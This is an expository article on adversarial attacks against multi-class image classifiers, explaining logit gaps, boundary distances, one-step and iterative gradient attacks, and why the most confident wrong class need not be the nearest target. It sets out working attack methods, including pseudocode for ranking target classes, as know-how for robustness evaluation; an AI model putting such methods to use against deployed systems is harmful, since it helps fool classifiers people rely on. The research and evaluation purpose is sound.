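# Estimating the nearest decision boundary in multi-class adversarial attacks with one-step approximations

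## Classifiers, decision boundaries and the two kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known examples are photographs, where a change too faint for a person to notice can switch a model's answer from "whale" to "turtle". Researchers also use such changes to measure how robust a model is at a given input. A natural measure is the size of the smallest change that alters the model's answer. With two classes the answer can change in only one way, but with a thousand it can change in 999 ways, each with its own minimum size of change, and the measurement is right only if the attack finds the smallest. Running a full attack on every class is slow, so attacks commonly use an estimate to choose which class to target, and a wrong choice makes the model appear more robust than it is.

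### Scores, gaps and boundaries

A classifier with $K$ classes takes an input $x$ (for an image, a list of pixel values, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1) and computes one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits, written $z_1(x), \dots, z_K(x)$. As Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set it out, a last step called softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities:

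$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the highest probability. Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so this class also has the highest logit.

Suppose a model with four classes gives a picture the logits 5.0 for cat, 3.0 for dog, 2.5 for fox and −1.0 for truck. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 82%, 11%, 7% and 0.2%. The model predicts cat. Dog is the runner-up class, which is the wrong class with the highest score on the unmodified input.

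Write $c$ for the class the model predicts on the unmodified input. The gap to another class $k$ is

$$g_k(x) = z_c(x) - z_k(x),$$

which in the example is 2.0 for dog, 2.5 for fox and 6.0 for truck. (It is also the logarithm of $p_c/p_k$, so nothing is lost by working with logits. Something is gained, in fact: when a model is very confident its probabilities sit so close to 0 and 1 that they barely respond to small changes in the input, while the logits still do.) As long as every gap is positive the prediction stays cat. Once the gap to fox falls below zero, fox outscores cat and the prediction has to change.

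The decision boundary between $c$ and $k$ is the set of inputs where $g_k(x) = 0$, that is, where the two classes tie. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, define one such boundary for every pair of classes, and define the distance from an input to it as the size of the smallest change that produces the tie. In symbols, the boundary distance to class $k$ is

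$$d_k(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad g_k(x+\delta) = 0,$$

where $\delta$ is the change and $\|\delta\|$ its size. A model with 1,000 classes has 499,500 pairs, but only the 999 that involve the predicted class matter for a given input. In general there are $K-1$ boundaries to consider, and the distance that counts for robustness is the smallest of the $K-1$ values $d_k(x)$.

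Under that definition, the boundary between cat and dog includes points where the two tie but fox outscores both. Crossing the boundary there doesn't change the model's prediction, which is already fox. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) therefore uses a stricter definition, under which two classes must tie for the highest score among all classes. Both definitions give the same nearest boundary, because on a straight line from the original picture to a point where cat and dog tie below fox, fox must tie with cat at some closer point.

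If the logits were linear functions of the input, every boundary would be a flat plane. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) describe the region where such a model predicts $c$ as a polyhedron containing the original input, with the smallest harmful change running straight to the closest face. The boundaries of deep networks bend, which makes the smallest change harder to find. Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that deciding whether a harmful change of a given size exists is NP-complete for networks built from sums, multiplications and ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero). This is true whether or not the attacker names the wrong class in advance. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case, so practical work relies on searches that may miss the minimum and on approximations such as the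 linearised distance, which is computed as if the boundaries were flat.

### The size of a change

"Smallest" means nothing until somebody says how to measure a change. Three measures dominate the literature. The ℓ0 size counts how many pixels changed at all. The ℓ2 size is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single pixel. (Some studies add ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes.)

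Take an image of three pixels with values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and two ways of changing it:

| Change to the three pixels | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: +0.3, 0, −0.4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| B: +0.3, +0.3, −0.3 | 3 | 0.52 | 0.3 |

Change A is smaller by ℓ0 and ℓ2, and change B is smaller by ℓ∞. Suppose that, whichever measure is used, A is the smallest change that reaches "dog" and B is the smallest that reaches "fox". Then dog is the nearest class in ℓ2 and fox is the nearest in ℓ∞, for the same image and the same model. A statement about the nearest boundary therefore needs to specify the measure. None of these measures matches human perception perfectly, as Carlini and Wagner point out. The measures are conventions that let different studies compare results.

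### One step and many steps

Unless stated otherwise, the attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters. This is called the white-box setting. It is the right default for measuring robustness because a model that withstands an attacker with full access also withstands one with less.

An attacker with full access to the model can compute gradients. The gradient of a number with respect to the input lists, for each pixel, the rate at which the number changes as that pixel changes. Backpropagation computes the whole list with one forward run through the model to get the scores and one backward run to get the gradient. Each run is called a pass, and an attack's computation is usually measured in passes.

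The fast gradient sign method is the classic one-step attack, meaning one that changes the input only once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, take the loss $L$, the number that training tries to make small and that grows as the model's confidence in the right answer falls. They compute its gradient and move every pixel by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

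$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big),$$

where $y$ is the correct class. Their argument for why so crude a step works is about dimension. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and average weight size $m$, the step shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so moving each by 8/255 (about 0.03, a common limit in this field) shifts the score by roughly 96 times the average weight. Many invisible changes add up to a large one. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on handwritten digits, the method pushed a simple softmax classifier to an error rate of 99.9% and a deeper network to 89.4%.

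The formula does not specify a wrong class, but with the standard cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, the step is weighted towards the wrong classes to which the model already assigns higher probability, regardless of their distance. On an input the model classifies correctly, the gradient is a sum of the directions that close the gap between the correct class and each wrong class, with each direction weighted by that wrong class's current probability. In the cat example, dog gets about 62% of the total weight, fox 37% and truck 1%.

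Projected gradient descent repeats the idea. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, take a sign step of a smaller size $\alpha$, recompute the gradient at the new point, and step again. Whenever the total change exceeds the limit $\varepsilon$, they bring the input back to the nearest point within it:

$$x^{i+1} = \Pi\big(x^i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^i, y))\big),$$

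where $\Pi$ is that correction. They usually start from a random point inside the limit and often restart several times. This costs more (a hundred steps take about 200 passes, against two for the gradient in the one-step method), but the attack can follow a boundary that curves. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, warn against relying on the fast gradient sign method alone, because some defences make the gradient at the original image useless without removing the adversarial examples around it. If a many-step attack ever does worse than a one-step attack, they add, it probably contains a mistake.

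A small change turns either method into a targeted attack, which picks one wrong class $t$, the target, and steps so as to lower the loss for $t$. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer. The distinction is less sharp in practice. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses the target to steer the search, but counts a run as a success if it reaches some other wrong class first.

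### Finding the smallest change, or any change within a limit

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, sort gradient-based attacks into two families by what they try to achieve. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that causes misclassification. Its result for each image is a distance, and researchers summarise a test set by the mean or median. A fixed-budget attack gets a limit $\varepsilon$ and looks for any misclassification within it. Its result for each image is a yes or no, and the summary is the robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. (If the model was wrong to begin with, the smallest change is zero and the input counts as a failure at every budget.)

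Distances carry more information than the results of a fixed-budget attack. Once every image has a distance, robust accuracy at any budget is the share of images whose distance exceeds that budget. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Roli and colleagues prefer minimum-norm attacks because they don't have to be rerun for each new budget. Getting distances from a fixed-budget attack means repeating it at many values of $\varepsilon$. Even so, the usual benchmark is still AutoAttack, a fixed-budget suite run at a single $\varepsilon$. When Scionis and colleagues moved $\varepsilon$ away from its customary value in ℓ2 tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, 17 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking.

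Aiming at the wrong class also affects the two goals differently. Suppose the earlier cat picture has ℓ2 boundary distances of 0.5 to fox, 0.8 to dog and 2.0 to truck. A minimum-norm attack has to aim at fox to find the smallest distance. If it aims at dog and otherwise works perfectly, it returns 0.8, which is 60% too large, and that error raises the average regardless of the results on other images.

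The effect of targeting the wrong class in a fixed-budget attack depends on the budget. At a limit of 1.0, dog and fox are both within reach, so aiming at dog still works. At 0.6, only fox is within reach, so an attack aimed at dog fails and the evaluation wrongly records the image as robust. At 0.3, no class is within reach and the choice doesn't matter. The choice of target therefore affects a fixed-budget evaluation only on images whose nearest boundary lies inside the budget while the chosen one lies outside.

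### Why attack results are upper bounds

An attack that succeeds has produced an actual altered input that the model gets wrong. The nearest boundary can be no farther away than that input, though it may well be closer. Every distance from a successful attack is therefore an upper bound on the true distance, and robust accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, since a failed search does not show that there was nothing to find. (A bare estimate such as the linearised distance comes with no altered input to check, and can err in either direction.) For a targeted attack that ends in its target class $t$, the excess has two parts:

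$$\text{distance found} \;\ge\; d_t(x) \;\ge\; \min_{k \neq c} d_k(x)$$

The first inequality is slack when the search towards $t$ fails to find the smallest perturbation that reaches it. The second is slack when another class has a nearer boundary, which searching further towards $t$ cannot fix. Exhaustive search removes this second error by running a full targeted attack on every incorrect class.

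Researchers can measure the first kind on very small networks, where exact methods still finish. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) ran a strong iterative attack on a network with fewer than 100 hidden units, pushing ten digit images towards each of the nine wrong classes. They then used a formal verifier to look for the true minimum. In ℓ∞, where the verifier finished, the attack's distances were on average within about 12% of the minimum, but in many individual cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below what the attack had found. Combining attacks gives closer estimates, and Marro and Lombardi overshot the exact distance by only 2% to 5% on average when they kept the best result of seven attacks on small networks. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because nobody has comparable exact figures for large models.

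Weak attacks can overestimate the distance to the boundary by far more. On GoogLeNet, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained an average relative ℓ2 change of 0.0019 with their own iterative method and 0.047 with the fast gradient sign method, about 25 times larger. The comparison is slightly unfair to the fast gradient sign method, because it is designed for ℓ∞ and they used one $\varepsilon$ for the whole dataset, large enough to fool the model on 90% of the images. But anyone who took the larger figure as the distance to the boundary would have thought the model far more robust than it was.

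These errors all overstate robustness, so they do not cancel out over a large test set. Testing ten thousand images instead of a hundred gives a more precise average of numbers that are each too high or, at best, exact. Corrections therefore lower the reported figures. Pintor and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 defence whose creators reported 62.5% robust accuracy for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Stronger attacks had since lowered that figure to 59.5%. A poorly chosen target class inflates a robustness figure just as any other weakness in the attack does.

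## Why the most confident wrong class need not be the nearest

The runner-up class, the wrong class with the highest logit, need not have the nearest decision boundary. It trails the top class by the smallest gap, but that gap is a difference between scores. Converting it into the size of the input change needed to reach the boundary requires the closing rate, which is how fast the gap shrinks as the input changes, and this rate can be very different for different classes. Attacks that have to pick one target often pick the runner-up because a single forward pass identifies it with little computation and the smallest gap seems likely to need the smallest change. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026), which describes an attack for models whose gradients the attacker cannot see, even calls this class the "nearest competitor".

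### The exact distance in a linear classifier

If the logits are linear functions of the input, the conversion is exact. Give each class $k$ a weight vector $w_k$ and a bias $b_k$, so that $z_k(x) = w_k \cdot x + b_k$. With $c$ again the predicted class, the gap to class $k$ is

$$g_k(x) = (w_c - w_k)\cdot x + (b_c - b_k).$$

Changing the input by $\delta$ changes this gap by $(w_c - w_k)\cdot\delta$. The gap's gradient is therefore $w_c - w_k$ everywhere, and the closing rate is the length of that vector.

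By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of ℓ2 size $s$ can lower the gap by at most $s\,\|w_c - w_k\|$. Bringing the gap to zero therefore takes a change of size at least $g_k(x)/\|w_c - w_k\|$. A change of exactly this size is enough if it points straight against the gradient:

$$\delta_k = -\frac{g_k(x)}{\|w_c - w_k\|^2}\,(w_c - w_k), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d_k(x) = \frac{g_k(x)}{\|w_c - w_k\|}.$$

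For ℓ∞ changes, the denominator is instead the sum of the absolute weight differences. If two classes have identical weights, the gap between them never changes, so there is no boundary to reach. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, compare the numerator to a distance to cover and the denominator to a speed. Ranking classes by confidence uses only the numerator.

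The formula gives the distance to a tie between $c$ and $k$, but a third class may already outscore both at that point. This cannot happen at the nearest boundary, because the third class would have tied with $c$ at a closer point. The smallest change that alters the prediction therefore leads to the class with the smallest of the $K-1$ ratios $d_k$, and its size is that ratio.

It follows that the runner-up $r$ loses its place as the nearest class whenever some class $k$ closes faster by a larger factor than it trails:

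$$\frac{\|w_c - w_k\|}{\|w_c - w_r\|} > \frac{g_k(x)}{g_r(x)}.$$

In the earlier cat picture, the gaps were 2.0 to dog and 2.5 to fox. Fox is nearer than dog as soon as its gap closes more than 1.25 times as fast. (The distances of 0.8 and 0.5 given there would mean closing rates of 2.5 and 5 if the boundaries were flat.)

The runner-up class may be slow to catch up with the predicted class. Suppose cat and dog have similar weights because both scores depend on fur and ears. A picture of a cat then gets a high dog score, so the gap between the two scores is small. But most changes that raise the dog score also raise the cat score, so the gap shrinks slowly. A less similar class may start further behind but catch up with a smaller change to the image. How often this happens in trained networks is an empirical question.

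### A three-class example

Take a linear classifier with two inputs and three classes, and place the input at the origin, where each logit equals the bias.

| Class | Weights | Bias and logit | Probability | Gap | Closing rate | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (predicted) | (0, 0) | 2 | 67% | – | – | – |
| 2 (runner-up) | (0.5, 0) | 1 | 24% | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | (0, 4) | 0 | 9% | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

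Class 3's logit gap to class 1 is twice that of class 2, but it closes eight times as fast. Moving the input to (0, 0.5) raises the logit of class 3 to 2, which ties it with class 1, while the logit of class 2 stays at 1. The nearest tie between classes 1 and 2 is at (2, 0). An attack aimed at class 2, the runner-up, would therefore give four times the smallest change needed to reach a decision boundary, even if it found that tie exactly.

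The example also exposes a slip in the printed form of the rule. Lemma 3.1 of Melamed and colleagues selects the class that minimises

$$\frac{(w_k - w_c)\cdot x}{\|w_k - w_c\|}.$$

This expression omits the biases, so at the origin it is zero for both wrong classes. With the biases included, it is −2 for class 2 and −0.5 for class 3. Both values are negative because every wrong class has a lower logit than the predicted class. The minimum is therefore −2, which selects the farthest class. The proof drops the absolute value because the numerator must be positive, but that condition applies to the altered input, after the attack has succeeded.

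The argument is sound once the gap has a positive sign, as in the formula for $d_k$ above. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) gives the corresponding rule for DeepFool with absolute values. MALT, the attack that Melamed and colleagues built on the lemma, scores classes by the lemma's signed ratio, with logits in the numerator and gradients in place of weights. It then takes the "top" classes, which puts the nearest class first if it sorts the scores from highest to lowest. Someone who implemented the lemma as printed, biases included, would start with the worst target.

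### Two photographs with low-ranked targets

Deep networks are not linear, so the example proves only that confidence can mislead in principle. Melamed and colleagues also show two photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, on which relying on confidence misled an actual evaluation. AutoAttack, which could change each pixel by at most 4/255, failed on both images. Its targeted attacks try only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.

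For each photograph they then ran a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its step size automatically. The attack failed when it targeted the wrong class with the highest logit, but succeeded when it targeted a class that MALT had chosen by comparing gaps with closing rates. That class ranked 18th by logit for one photograph and 52nd for the other, so neither could have appeared on a list of the top nine. Their appendix adds five more ImageNet images and nine from CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes.

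In each case, a low-ranked class had a boundary inside the budget, and attacks targeting higher-ranked classes found none. The low-ranked class may still not have been the nearest, because the failed attacks could have missed a closer boundary. Melamed and colleagues also picked these images because AutoAttack had failed on them. Images on which MALT succeeds and AutoAttack fails are rare, since MALT lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.07 percentage points more than AutoAttack did on any model in their benchmarks.

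### Margin consistency

There is good evidence that confidence carries information about distance, at least on models trained to resist attacks. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) compared the logit margin, or gap to the runner-up class, with the distance to the nearest boundary with any other class for each of 10,000 test images. They estimated the distance in ℓ∞ with FAB, an untargeted minimum-norm attack. To check these estimates, they compared the robust accuracy the distances imply at 8/255 with AutoAttack's figure. The two differed by 1.3 percentage points on average for CIFAR-10 models and by about half a point for CIFAR-100 models.

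They call a model margin-consistent if, of any two inputs, the one with the smaller gap is always closer to the boundary. To measure how nearly a model meets this condition, they used Kendall's τ, which is the share of image pairs that the gap and the distance to the boundary rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Perfect agreement gives 1, and a τ of 0.74 means that the gap puts about 87% of pairs in the right order, ties aside. Of 19 CIFAR-10 models, 17 scored between 0.68 and 0.82, and the other two scored 0.28 and 0.43. Thirteen CIFAR-100 models scored between 0.74 and 0.85, and five ImageNet models, tested on 1,000 images, scored between 0.63 and 0.78.

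The gap is useful for finding fragile inputs with little compute. On the CIFAR-10 model with the highest τ, a threshold on the gap that flagged 95% of the images with an adversarial example within 8/255 also flagged 13% of the images without one. On the model with the lowest τ, the false alarm rate was 83%.

However, τ compares images with each other. Each image contributes one gap and one distance, and the calculation never compares two classes for the same image. A model can be perfectly margin-consistent on a set of inputs while the runner-up is the wrong target for every one of them. The three-class classifier behaves this way on the following four inputs:

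| Input | Gap to class 2 | Gap to class 3 | Distance to class 2 | Distance to class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| (0.4, 0.1) | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| (1.2, 0.3) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Down the table, the gap to the runner-up falls from 1.0 to 0.4 and the distance to the nearest boundary falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The two rank every pair of rows the same way, so τ is 1, yet class 2 is the runner-up in all four rows and class 3 is four times closer. A low τ doesn't show that the runner-up is not the nearest class, either. If closing rates varied widely from image to image but were equal for all classes within an image, τ would be lower even though the runner-up would always be the nearest class.

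All the layers of a network except the last turn an image into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer is a linear classifier on those features. The linear formula, with the last layer's weights in the denominator, therefore gives exact distances in feature space. Ngnawé and colleagues replaced the plain gap with the smallest distance to any other class in feature space, which *Decision boundaries and convex hulls in the feature space* (2022) also computes, and τ changed by at most 0.04. This is probably because the last-layer weight vectors of these models are nearly equally far apart. If they were exactly equally far apart, the runner-up would always be the nearest class in feature space.

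An attacker changes pixels rather than features, and the earlier layers may turn a small pixel change into a large movement along one direction in feature space but a small movement along another. The gaps to two classes can therefore close at the same rate in feature space but at very different rates in the image. The order of the classes by distance would carry over from feature space to the image if the earlier layers scaled all the relevant directions by the same factor. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest something similar to explain margin consistency, and they find that distances in feature space and in pixels correlate across images, rather than across classes for a single image.

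The gap to the runner-up can also guarantee a minimum distance to every boundary, but only when combined with a limit on how fast the logits can change. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves that a change to the input can alter the prediction only if this gap is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the ℓ2 size of the resulting change in the logits. If the logits never move by more than $L$ per unit of change to the input, every boundary is therefore at least $g_r(x)/(\sqrt{2}L)$ away. In the three-class example, $L$ is 4, so every boundary is at least 0.18 away, while the nearest is actually 0.5 away. The bound applies the same worst-case rate to all classes, so it cannot show which class's boundary is nearest.

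### How often the runner-up is the nearest class

No study appears to have counted how often the most confident wrong class is also the nearest. A count would need the boundary distance to every wrong class for a large set of images, along with each class's rank by confidence. In *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) set up this kind of calculation for handwritten digits. They looked for the closest boundary point between the predicted digit and each of the other nine. They used it to study mistakes, and found that when the network misread an image, the class with the closest boundary was the correct one.

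The closest available evidence comes from *On the reversibility of adversarial attacks* (Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2022), which reports the classes that untargeted attacks ended in on photographs of 365 kinds of scene. DeepFool, which moves at every step towards the class with the smallest linearised distance, ended in the most confident wrong class, the runner-up, for 73% of images on AlexNet, 67% on ResNet-18 and 66% on ResNet-50. On each network, it ended in one of the four most confident wrong classes at least 92% of the time. A wrong class picked at random would be the runner-up only once in 364 tries, so confidence is a strong guide. Still, an attack aimed only at the runner-up would have chosen a different class from DeepFool for 27% to 34% of images, depending on the network.

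These percentages are rough, partly because DeepFool only approximates the nearest boundary. The ResNet figures are also all multiples of 1/76, which suggests that they come from far fewer images than the 18,250 in the test half of the data. The individual AlexNet figures add up to 94.7%, but the table gives their total as 97.1%.

The fast gradient sign method ended in the runner-up class less often, for 30% to 41% of images. Its large single step does not stop at the first boundary, so the final class is weaker evidence of which boundary is nearest. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Probabilistically Compact Loss with Logit Constraints* (2020) reports that on CIFAR-10, each time the perturbation was made larger, most of the newly successful attacks ended in the runner-up class. This pattern was most consistent with an iterative attack. It fits the guess that the runner-up class is nearest,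 but may partly arise because cross-entropy attacks tend to move images towards the classes with the highest probability.

The runner-up should be the nearest class most often when it is almost level with the predicted class. If class 2 in the example trailed by 0.1 instead of 1, its distance would be 0.2, making it the nearest class despite its slow closing rate. Near-ties matter a great deal at small budgets. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) attributes the ease of fooling models to the many inputs with a tiny gap to the runner-up. On inputs that need a larger change, several wrong classes may trail by similar amounts, so modest differences in closing rate determine which is nearest.

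Even a direct count would depend on which attack was used, because attacks return upper bounds on the distances to the boundaries. For each of 1,000 images, *Adversarial Ink* (2023) recorded which digit the smallest successful change produced. For images of a 9, one of its algorithms most often produced a 7 (42% of cases), while another most often produced a 4 (63%).

### How much farther away a chosen class lies

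An attack that aims at the wrong class needs a larger change to the image, and how much larger depends on how much farther away that class is than the nearest one. Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality*, measured something close to this on three image collections with 10 to 30 classes, at resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. At each resolution, they took the most robust of 16 models and searched for the smallest changes that caused any error, then for the smallest that reached each particular class. They compared the mean squared change per pixel at which each attack succeeded on 90% of the images.

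Averaged over targets, a targeted attack needed 2.2 to 3.9 times the mean squared change of an untargeted attack. The hardest target needed 3.0 to 6.5 times. Distance scales with the square root of mean squared change, so the target class was about 1.5 to 2 times as far away on average, and the hardest about 1.7 to 2.5 times. Goradel and colleagues call the increase limited, and these figures are no evidence that most classes lie vastly farther away than the nearest one.

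The ratios describe whole test sets, and the ratio for a single image may be much larger or smaller, because the image that sets the 90% mark for one attack need not be the one that sets it for the other. The untargeted attack may also have missed the nearest boundary on some images, which would make the ratios too low. However, the averages cover all targets, and the runner-up is probably closer than most of them.

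Goradel and colleagues also prove that the extra distance becomes negligible relative to the total as the number of pixels grows, if every class occupies at least a fixed share of the input space and no class is too concentrated. Their own measurements suggest that real image classes are too concentrated for such bounds to be informative. In their experiments, the ratio of distances did fall as resolution increased for photographs of vegetable seeds, from about 2 to 1.5. For AI-generated images, it fell from 1.9 to 1.5 but rose back to 2 at the highest resolution. They suspect numerical error there because the changes were so small.

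## Computing a one-step distance to each class from gradients

In a linear classifier, the distance to each boundary is exactly the gap divided by the closing rate. A deep network has no single weight vector per class to put into that formula, because its logits respond differently to the same change at different inputs. Its gradients describe the response at one input, so the linearised distance uses them in place of the weights. This gives an estimated distance for every wrong class without a search.

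### The formula and its dual norm

After a small change $\delta$ to the input $x$, the gap to class $k$ is approximately

$$g_k(x+\delta) \approx g_k(x) + \nabla g_k(x)\cdot\delta, \qquad\text{where}\qquad \nabla g_k(x) = \nabla z_c(x) - \nabla z_k(x).$$

Elsayed and colleagues set the right-hand side to zero and solve for the smallest $\delta$. The size of that change is the linearised distance:

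$$\tilde d_k(x) = \frac{g_k(x)}{\|\nabla g_k(x)\|_q}.$$

The subscript $q$ is there because the closing rate depends on how one measures the change. If the measure is ℓp, the denominator has to be the largest drop in the gap, to first order, that a change of ℓp size 1 can produce. Mathematicians call this quantity the dual norm of the gradient. It is the ℓq norm with $1/p + 1/q = 1$, which gives three common cases:

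| Measure of the change | Dual norm of the gradient | Change that closes the gap fastest |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | ℓ2: root of the summed squares | each pixel moves in proportion to its gradient |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1: sum of the absolute values | all pixels move equally far, each against the sign of its gradient |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞: largest absolute value | only the pixel with the largest gradient moves |

The last two rows follow from how each norm limits the change. Under ℓ∞, every pixel can change by up to $s$, so the best change moves each pixel by the full $s$ and reduces the gap by $s$ times the sum of the absolute gradients. Under ℓ1, the changes to all pixels can total at most $s$, so the best change applies all of it to the pixel with the largest absolute gradient.

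Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, use a general expression for the best direction in their attack on defences that pick one of several models at random. With $v$ for the gap's gradient, pixel $i$ moves by

$$-\,\mathrm{sign}(v_i)\,\frac{|v_i|^{\,q-1}}{\|v\|_q^{\,q-1}}$$

per unit of distance, and multiplying by $\tilde d_k$ gives the full change. For ℓ2, this is the step already derived for linear classifiers. For ℓ∞, it is a sign step like that of the fast gradient sign method, except that it follows the gradient of one gap instead of the loss, and the gap determines its size.

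### The procedure

In pseudocode, the whole calculation for one image is:

```
input: model, image x, measure p (1, 2 or infinity)

q = infinity if p is 1;  2 if p is 2;  1 if p is infinity
z = logits of the model at x               # one forward pass
c = class with the highest logit

for every other class k:
    v = gradient of (z[c] - z[k]) at x     # one backward pass
    distance[k] = (z[c] - z[k]) / (norm(v, q) + tiny)

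sort the classes by distance, smallest first
```

The constant `tiny` prevents division by zero where a gap does not change with the input. Elsayed and colleagues use a value such as $10^{-6}$.

The two classes' gradients have to be subtracted before taking the norm. Suppose the cat logit has the gradient (5, 0), the dog logit (4, 0) and the truck logit (0, 1). Dog's own gradient is four times as long as truck's, but the cat and dog logits rise and fall together, so the gap to dog closes at a rate of only 1, while the gap to truck closes at a rate of 5.1. The introduction to the MALT paper incorrectly describes the method as dividing a class's confidence by the norm of that class's own gradient. The algorithm that Melamed and colleagues give later in the paper correctly uses the difference of the two gradients.

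Many models rescale the pixel values before the first layer, often by a different factor for each colour channel. The gradient has to be taken with respect to the original pixels, on their scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise the distances are in the rescaled units, and unequal factors can change which classes appear closer.

### How the nearest class depends on the measure

Suppose an image has two pixels, and two wrong classes, A and B, each score 1 below the predicted class. The gradient of this score gap is (3, 0) for A and (2, 2) for B.

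| Measure | Distance to A | Distance to B | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 1/3 = 0.333 | 1/√8 = 0.354 | A |
| ℓ∞ | 1/3 = 0.333 | 1/4 = 0.25 | B |
| ℓ1 | 1/3 = 0.333 | 1/2 = 0.5 | A |

To reach A, the attacker has to lower the first pixel by 0.333, and changing the second pixel doesn't help. To reach B under ℓ∞, the attacker lowers both pixels by 0.25, and each contributes half of the required drop. Under ℓ∞, changing the second pixel by as much as the first doesn't increase the distance, so classes whose gradient spreads over many pixels tend to be closer.

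The ratio of a gradient's ℓ1 norm to its ℓ2 norm measures how evenly the gradient is spread across its components. It is 1 if only one component is nonzero and $\sqrt{n}$ if all $n$ components have equal magnitude. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 388, so the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances could in principle disagree greatly. They probably disagree much less in practice, because they rank the classes differently only if the ratio differs between classes for the same image. In the example, the ratios are 1 for A and 1.41 for B, which was enough to swap two classes at similar distances.

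MALT's choice of norm is unclear. Melamed and colleagues derive the score for ℓ2 changes but run their benchmark attacks with ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The norm in the printed score has no subscript. It most naturally means ℓ2, because it follows a lemma about ℓ2, but the ℓ1 norm of the gradient would be the right one for an ℓ∞ attack. Anyone who reuses the released code should check which norm it computes. If it computes ℓ2, the results are still valid, because every success is a real altered image within the ℓ∞ budget, but a better-matched score might have found a few more. The loss is probably small, since MALT attacks nine classes per image and a slightly wrong order matters only if it pushes a vulnerable class off the list.

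The same ratio can also determine how far to search instead of which class to target. Scionis and colleagues' minimum-norm version of projected gradient descent uses a first-order estimate with the dual norm to set the initial search radius for each image. Their targeted runs still aim at the nine wrong classes with the highest confidence.

### Why logits work better than probabilities

Applying the same procedure to the softmax probabilities would give a different distance estimate, although the decision boundary would be the same. The estimate treats the scores as linear between the input and the boundary, and softmax adds a nonlinearity to them.

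With two classes and linear logits, one can calculate the damage exactly. If the gap is $g$ and its gradient has length $\|w\|$, the true distance is $g/\|w\|$. The difference between the two probabilities is $\tanh(g/2)$. Dividing this difference by the length of its own gradient gives

$$\frac{\tanh(g/2)}{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sech}^2(g/2)\,\|w\|} = \frac{\sinh g}{\|w\|},$$

which is too large by a factor of $\sinh(g)/g$:

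| Gap in logits | Estimate from probabilities, as a multiple of the true distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.81 |
| 5 | 14.8 |
| 10 | 1,101 |

The more confident the model is, the more this estimate exaggerates the distance.

With three or more classes, the distortion can also change which class appears nearest. Suppose the earlier three-class classifier, with logits of 2, 1 and 0 at the origin, has its class 3 weights reduced from (0, 4) to (0, 1.5). The true distances are now 2 to class 2, the runner-up, and 1.33 to class 3. Estimates computed from logits match both distances exactly, but those computed from probabilities are 2.30 and 2.57. The runner-up then wrongly appears nearest, which is the mistake that dividing by the closing rate was meant to correct. The estimate for class 3 is less accurate because its probability starts at only 9%, where softmax is flatter.

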